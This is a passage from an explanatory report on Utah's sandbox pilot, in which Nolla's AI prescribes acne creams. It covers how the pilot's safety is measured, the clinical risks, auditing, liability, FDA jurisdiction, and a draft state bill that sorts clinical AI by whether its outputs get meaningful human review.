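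For the same reason, a clean record would be weak evidence that the AI prescribes safely. These creams so rarely put anyone in hospital that a system choosing among them at random would probably also treat 500 patients without a serious event. The condition is still useful because a single serious event would be surprising enough to justify stopping the pilot.

The AI must also not miss any hard stop, but a perfect record proves little if few patients trigger one. If only two of the first 100 patients report a pregnancy, the AI has had only two chances to miss that hard stop. Nolla can test the rules much more thoroughly with invented patients, and should have done so before the launch. Neither method catches a patient who does not yet know she is pregnant.

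In the third stage, the problem is finding the errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them are wrong. A doctor who reads a random 10% has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of the errors. If the errors continue at that rate, the chance rises to about 96% over three months. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover a persistent fault, but up to 30 patients would have received a wrong prescription by then.

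A review that finds an error may still give only a rough estimate of how common errors are. If doctors find one wrong prescription in a sample of 100, the true error rate could be 1%, but it could also be as high as about 5%. These calculations also assume that the doctor recognises the mistake. If a patient's photographs do not show what distinguishes rosacea from acne, the doctor may repeat the AI's error, however many cases the state requires doctors to read.

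The state could make better use of doctors' time by having them read more of the cases in which the AI was least certain or the patient had not improved after eight weeks, rather than choosing every case at random. It would still need a smaller random sample, because the AI can also be wrong when it is confident.

### What could go wrong with an acne cream

Irritation is the most common harm, and tretinoin also makes skin burn more easily in the sun. Patients usually recover if they use less of the cream or stop. An app can warn them and suggest using it every other night at first, just as a doctor can in person, and its weekly check-ins may detect problems sooner than a doctor's follow-up appointment.

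A wrong diagnosis is a greater concern because both the patient and the AI may miss it. Besides rosacea, acne can resemble a yeast infection of the hair follicles. Clindamycin does not kill yeast and may worsen the infection. Most such mistakes lead to some weeks of useless treatment. More rarely, a spot that does not heal is a basal cell carcinoma, a common and slow-growing skin cancer, and months of acne cream would delay its removal. This cancer is rare in young adults, but the pilot's published exclusions do not include an upper age limit.

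The AI cannot prescribe isotretinoin pills, so it is easy to overstate the danger in pregnancy from retinoids, the group of drugs that includes tretinoin. Studies of women who used tretinoin cream early in pregnancy have not shown a clear rise in birth defects, but they were too small to rule one out, so doctors generally advise against using it. Utah's exclusion of pregnant patients is therefore a sensible precaution. Failing to identify a pregnancy would be a serious failure of the app's rules, though the baby would very probably be unharmed.

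Antibiotic resistance is a different sort of harm because much of it falls on people other than the patient. To limit it, doctors usually combine clindamycin with benzoyl peroxide, an antiseptic that bacteria do not become resistant to, and keep the treatment short. The AI could follow both rules, perhaps more consistently than busy doctors do. But an error on this point in its treatment pathways would affect every patient who received clindamycin, and the damage would not show up within a year in either the agreement rate or the count of serious events.

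Clindamycin is also an exception to the claim by Nolla's chief executive that the drugs' only side effects are irritation and dryness. In rare cases, patients who used it on their skin have developed colitis, an inflammation of the bowel. An app that asks only about the patient's face each week could miss it.

Leaving acne untreated also carries risks. A month's delay does little damage to most people with mild acne, but someone who never gets an appointment may have scars for life. The 36-day wait that Nolla quotes probably comes from a survey by the staffing firm AMN Healthcare. Counsel Health, a company that sells online medical care, also cites that survey.

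Adults in the United States can also treat acne without a prescription, using benzoyl peroxide or adapalene, a retinoid similar to tretinoin. This weakens Nolla's argument about access, since patients can already get a reasonable treatment at a pharmacy. It also weakens the argument that a retinoid cream is too dangerous to use without a doctor's approval, because federal regulators already let people choose one themselves. For a healthy adult who does have acne, the AI adds little risk. The case for a doctor's review rests mainly on antibiotics and on patients whose condition isn't acne.

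### Who is checking the company's figures?

Utah tests a product before approving a pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires a demonstration version that officials can "red-team", or deliberately try to make fail. A company whose product includes generative AI must also submit the test cases from its own red-teaming. As evidence that a product works, the application form accepts academic papers, pre-launch tests, experience with similar products or clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, and it does not require a clinical trial.

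Practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed the design of Nolla's programme before approval, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's account of the company's press release. They could judge from the design whether the drug list and exclusions were sensible, but not how often the AI would recognise acne.

Stevens reported that Utah's wider healthcare announcement on 5 October included outside evaluators. The best indication of what outside evaluators will do in the acne pilot is its agreement, which lets auditors vetted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy receive data for "statistical validation" and evaluation.

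The auditors see only de-identified records, which could make a thorough audit difficult. The usual federal method for making health records anonymous requires a company to remove full-face photographs, which are the main evidence for an acne diagnosis. Without them, auditors could confirm that Nolla counted its disagreements correctly and that no patient with a recorded pregnancy got a prescription, but they could not tell whether patients had acne. Cropped images of cheeks and foreheads might solve the problem, or an expert could certify that another method keeps patients anonymous.

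Utah can draw on an advisory group that includes researchers from the University of Utah, Intermountain Health and Stanford, according to *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its medical licensing board. The slides list only some of the group's members and identify none of them as a dermatologist. The state also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals, so reviewers will have to divide their attention between those proposals and Nolla's data.

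No results from the acne pilot appear to have been made public by early December 2026. A two-month delay is not suspicious, since the first stage covers only 100 patients. But the shortage of evidence extends well beyond Nolla. On 2 December, Hughes (2026) reported in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is a lack of proof that its tools work, not policy. A coalition official sits on Utah's advisory group.

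The acne pilot could provide some of that proof at modest cost. Dermatologists could examine 100 of the app's patients in person, without knowing what the AI had concluded, and see them again after twelve weeks. These exams would test both the diagnosis and the treatment, which the agreement rate cannot do.

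## Who answers for a harmful AI prescription, and what rules has Utah proposed?

A patient harmed by Nolla's AI can still sue, and the company may not use its terms of service to prevent that. But Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, has pointed out that courts have not settled who is liable when an AI prescribes. In November 2026, Utah's Office of AI Policy posted draft legislation that would settle part of that question.

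### A patient's claim against Nolla

The agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy bars Nolla from using its user terms to "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla also had to submit those terms to the Office before the launch. Apps often include such disclaimers, so the ban gives patients some protection. But the clause does not mention arbitration, and Nolla might still try to send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

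A separate clause preserves the remedies of a patient who is "physically harmed", under any law that the agreement does not waive. Doctronic's agreement covers more, preserving the remedies of anyone "harmed by any action" of the AI. The difference probably matters little, because a scar or a burn is a physical harm, and a patient who only wasted money on the wrong cream could seek a remedy under consumer law. The Office says its agreements affect only the state's rules on professional practice, and a 2025 Utah law confirms that companies are liable for consumer protection violations that involve AI.

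Nolla's contract with the state also makes it responsible for monitoring its service, so the company could not easily blame the state if the weekly check-ins missed a worsening rash. Patients are not parties to that contract, so they might not be able to enforce Nolla's promise directly, but they could cite it in court as evidence of what the company should have done.

Before enrolling a patient, a company must either buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI-initiated care or insure itself, according to the FAQ of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A company that insures itself pays claims out of its own money, so a patient who sues may recover little if the company cannot pay. For a start-up that charges $4.99 a month, self-insurance is a weaker guarantee than a policy from an insurer.

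### Which rules the state agrees not to enforce

Utah's relief applies only to administrative enforcement by state regulators. It does not stop a patient's lawsuit or a criminal case.

Doctronic's agreement shows how such relief can work. In its Schedule A, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against three things:

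- the AI's renewal of prescriptions without a licence;
- breaches of certain telehealth rules, if the AI meets a modified version of them;
- unlicensed or unprofessional conduct by the doctor named on the renewals, if that doctor does nothing else and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

The rules stay on the books, and the promise lasts only while Doctronic keeps to its agreement.

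Nolla's AI raises a harder problem because it makes the first diagnosis. Under the Utah Code, it is unprofessional conduct to prescribe a drug without first obtaining enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify reasons to avoid the drug. With a renewal, a clinician has already done this. In the later stages of the acne pilot, the AI collects the information, and the doctor named on the prescription may never see it. Relief modeled on Doctronic's would have to protect that doctor from discipline, and it would excuse more than it does for a renewal.

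Doctronic's AI is also exempt from the requirement that telehealth providers create medical records and make them available to patients. That could matter in a lawsuit, because an acne patient's photographs and answers would be the main evidence of what information the AI had when it prescribed. The state's auditors see decision logs, but a patient's lawyer would want that patient's own file.

Nolla's relief covers its service "solely as outlined in the Proposal", the document that contains its safety rules, so the company may have the least protection for its worst mistakes. If a patient told the app she was pregnant and the AI prescribed tretinoin anyway, the Division could argue that the prescription fell outside the proposal and was subject to the ordinary licensing rules. Nolla could answer that some errors were expected and that the agreement already has a procedure for them.

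### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

The Office says that a physician's name on every prescription puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's Schedule A. The standards have not changed, but the agency that enforces them has promised not to enforce them against a doctor who only lends their name to prescriptions.

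The Office directs complaints about a practitioner's conduct to the Division, but the Division could not discipline Doctronic's named doctor for conduct that the promise covers. The patient would have to sue instead. The terms also give the doctor a reason not to telephone a patient to check on a doubtful case, because a doctor who does so loses this protection.

An interviewee told Drug Topics that Doctronic has accepted that the company and its physicians are liable for problems its AI causes. That helps patients, but in a malpractice case they would normally still have to show that a provider fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable provider would have done. It is unclear how that test applies to a doctor who never looked at the case. The carelessness might lie in missing the rosacea, or in letting software prescribe under the doctor's name at all. A patient could instead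 sue the company for a defective product, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

A JAMA Health Forum analysis of Doctronic's pilot credited Utah with meaningful safeguards but found that questions of accountability remained open, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Slides for a public meeting, published by the State of Utah, list supervision, liability and any standard of care for AI as "unsettled".

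The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made liability one of its research topics for 2026. According to its *Policy Work*, the Office wants responsibility to fall "where the real decision was made", and not simply on the person who is easiest to identify. By that standard, its own pilots have a weak point, because from stage two Nolla's AI makes the real decision, while the prescriber of record is the easiest person to identify.

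The AMA also wants to spread responsibility beyond doctors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA published a brief giving physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations separate duties. Doctors have an interest in this because patients usually sue them. But the argument is sound for a pilot in which the company designs the questions, chooses the images and sets the thresholds, and a doctor may see none of them.

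### Where federal law comes in

In the United States, states regulate the practice of medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. An AI that prescribes falls into both areas because choosing a drug for a patient is medical practice, and a program that diagnoses a disease from photographs can be a device. Utah can suspend only its own rules, and the Office says its pilots do not affect the FDA's authority.

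Nolla's app is probably a device in the legal sense. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions, but the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly, and Nolla's app does both. The FDA still does not have to act, and it often chooses not to enforce its rules against products it considers low-risk.

The FDA has so far stayed out of Utah's experiment, and in July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. That story was about Doctronic's renewals and ran three months before Nolla launched, so it is not evidence that the FDA examined the acne app or judged it safe. The FDA could also reverse this position more easily than a formal exemption, and Nolla's agreement with Utah would not protect the company if that happened.

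Federal law also helps explain why a doctor's name stays on each prescription. It requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to prescribe the drug, and Utah has not licensed the AI. A federal regulator or a court could still question whether a doctor's name is enough when the doctor has not considered the patient.

The AMA has called for the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to its risk. A discussion draft from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself. Utah, by contrast, now proposes to keep that kind of system inside its sandbox.

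### Three classes of clinical AI

On 24 November, the Office posted "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", a draft for the legislature's 2027 session that it had worked on with Representative Dave Shallenberger. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a commentary on the draft, reports that it had no bill number by 1 December and that the Office called it "not set in stone" and asked for comments.

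The draft sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides:

| Class | What the system does | Where it could operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision" | Anywhere, under the general rules |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, following an approved written protocol | Only under a regulatory mitigation agreement |
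| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review" | Only under a regulatory mitigation agreement |

A review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider judges "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it and is free to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that do not qualify:

- reading only a sample of the outputs;
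- reading an output once the patient already has it;
- making sure only that the software worked or that nobody left a form unfinished;
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it;
- leaving the review to a clinician with more outputs than anyone could handle, or without the time or information to judge each one.

The last item deals with the "rubber-stamp approval" that Public Citizen feared in Doctronic's pilot. It will also be the hardest to enforce. An inspector can easily see whether a doctor clicked "approve" before the pharmacy received a prescription, but not whether the doctor had enough time to think about it. The excerpts that Nonalgorithmic quotes include no limit on cases per hour.

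### Duties and lawsuits under the draft

Hospitals would have to record the version of every AI tool they run, its class and the patients it serves. They would also have to record who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who must be told about a failure and who answers a legal claim. They could not require anyone to use a tool as a condition of employment or payment. The state would enforce these duties through the facility's licence, so the rules may not apply to a company like Nolla, which treats patients through an app and may not have one.

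Hospitals would also have to find out how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs before using it. That may become harder on 28 December, when the federal government stops requiring makers of certified health record systems to disclose this information.

A company's main duties in the sandbox are to sign an agreement and submit to regular audits. The agreement could reduce a fine or give the company time to correct a violation, but it could not waive malpractice liability. The Office already follows that limit in practice, and the proposal would make it law.

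Under the malpractice provisions, using AI or declining to use it would not by itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who relied on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient could defeat this presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the mistake. The presumption would not protect a hospital or a developer.

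If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls it would count as a healthcare provider, and patients could sue them for malpractice. Controllers would include the developer and anyone else with the "authority or practical ability" to run, adjust, limit or switch off the system. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them without having to work out each one's share.

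This would remove much of the uncertainty about whom to sue. It could also help the companies. Utah's malpractice law gives providers certain protections, including a cap on damages for pain and suffering, and a controller that counted as a provider for every purpose would presumably get those protections too.

Juries would still decide what a reasonable provider should have noticed, and experiments suggest that AI affects their view. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% if an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% if readers learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A doctor who rejects an AI's correct suggestion may therefore run a greater legal risk than one who had no AI, which gives doctors another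 reason to go along with the AI.

In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, but 53% sided against one who had also read it beforehand. Nolla's reviewing doctors might therefore be less likely to lose in court if they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

### How the draft would classify the acne pilot

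Nonalgorithmic cites Doctronic's pilot as an example of a sandbox agreement but does not classify Nolla's. The classification below is this reference's own reading of the draft's definitions, not a ruling by the Office.

| Stage of Nolla's pilot | Meaningful review? | Likely class | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: two doctors approve in advance | Yes, if they have enough time and information | Assistive | Whether the patient sees the AI's diagnosis first |
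| Two: a doctor reviews every case afterwards | No, because the prescription has already gone out | Directive | Whether an AI that diagnoses can be merely directive |
| Three: a doctor reviews a sample | No | Integrated autonomous | Whether an approved protocol makes it directive |

Stage one fits the assistive class best. Two doctors decide on every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, and with 100 patients over at least four weeks, they should have time to consider each case. But they also need enough information. If five photographs and a questionnaire are not enough for them to tell acne from rosacea in a particular patient, even a careful review may not meet the definition.

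The review must take place before the output reaches the patient, and a diagnosis is an output too. Nolla says that patients get a treatment plan within minutes. If the app shows them the AI's plan before the doctors have approved it, the diagnosis has not had a meaningful review, even though the prescription has. Patients whom the AI turns away raise a similar question, because the two doctors only have to approve prescriptions.

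The pilot would leave the assistive class at the start of stage two. A doctor still reads every case, but reading it up to a week later does not meet that class's requirement. Read literally, the definitions of two other classes then apply. The directive class seems the natural fit, since the AI follows a written protocol that the state approved and a review comes later. But the AI also diagnoses and prescribes "without meaningful review", which is the definition of the integrated autonomous class.

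In stage three, most prescriptions get no later review, so "integrated autonomous" describes the system better. Nolla could fairly object that its AI chooses from eight creams under fixed rules and has much less freedom than the label suggests. The legislature could address this by stating which class takes priority when a system fits both.

For now, the choice between the two classes would matter little to the company, because both require a sandbox agreement and both make the controller answerable as a provider. Moving from assistive to either class would matter much more. Suppose the AI mistakes rosacea for acne in stage one and two doctors approve the cream. The doctors would benefit from the presumption unless a reasonable doctor would have recognised rosacea in the photographs. The patient could still sue Nolla, but only under existing law, which is uncertain. In stage two, the same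 patient would lose a medical safeguard but have a clearer legal claim, because they could sue Nolla as a healthcare provider and recover the full amount from it.

The prescriber of record might also be liable for the full amount. A doctor who can stop the AI from using their licence arguably has the "practical ability" to constrain it. If so, doctors would have good reason to ask for real control, or more money, before agreeing to be the prescriber of record. The same wording could also cover the Office, which can end the pilot at any time, though lawmakers are unlikely to have intended that.

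### "Without a doctor" and "without meaningful review"

The draft's definition is more exact than the headline phrase "without a doctor" because it specifies whose case the provider must evaluate, when, and what power the provider has to change the result. An editor who applied it in October would have had to report that the pilot began with meaningful review and could later continue without it.

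"Without meaningful review" would be correct for stage two under the draft, but it would not have made a good headline, because most readers would not guess that a doctor reads every case within a week. The Office calls the monthly audit in stage three "sampling oversight", although sampling would not count as meaningful review under its own draft.

### A rival model, and the timing for Nolla

Utah's draft would keep autonomous AI in temporary, supervised pilots. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, proposes a permanent licensing system. Its model bill would let states license companies to diagnose and prescribe through AI without a human supervising each case, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). A new company would get a provisional two-year licence and could then qualify for a full one by performing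 at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

Both proposals would make a company answer to patients much as a provider does, but they treat delays differently. In Utah's sandbox, a company cannot advance until it has met its targets, whereas under the Cicero bill a company could start if the regulator took too long to act.

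News searches found no published response to Utah's draft from Nolla, the AMA or the state's licensing board by early December. The board's members had asked for a doctor's assessment at every renewal, which the draft would not require because autonomous systems could still operate in the sandbox. Nonalgorithmic questioned who would carry out all the reviews that the draft requires of a healthcare system.

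New Utah laws usually start in May, so if the legislature passes the draft in early 2027, it could take effect during Nolla's first term. Nolla's agreement subjects the company to changes in the law and lets the Office require an amendment, but the existing terms continue until the parties sign one. On the fastest timetable, the pilot would have been in stage three for about four months by May.
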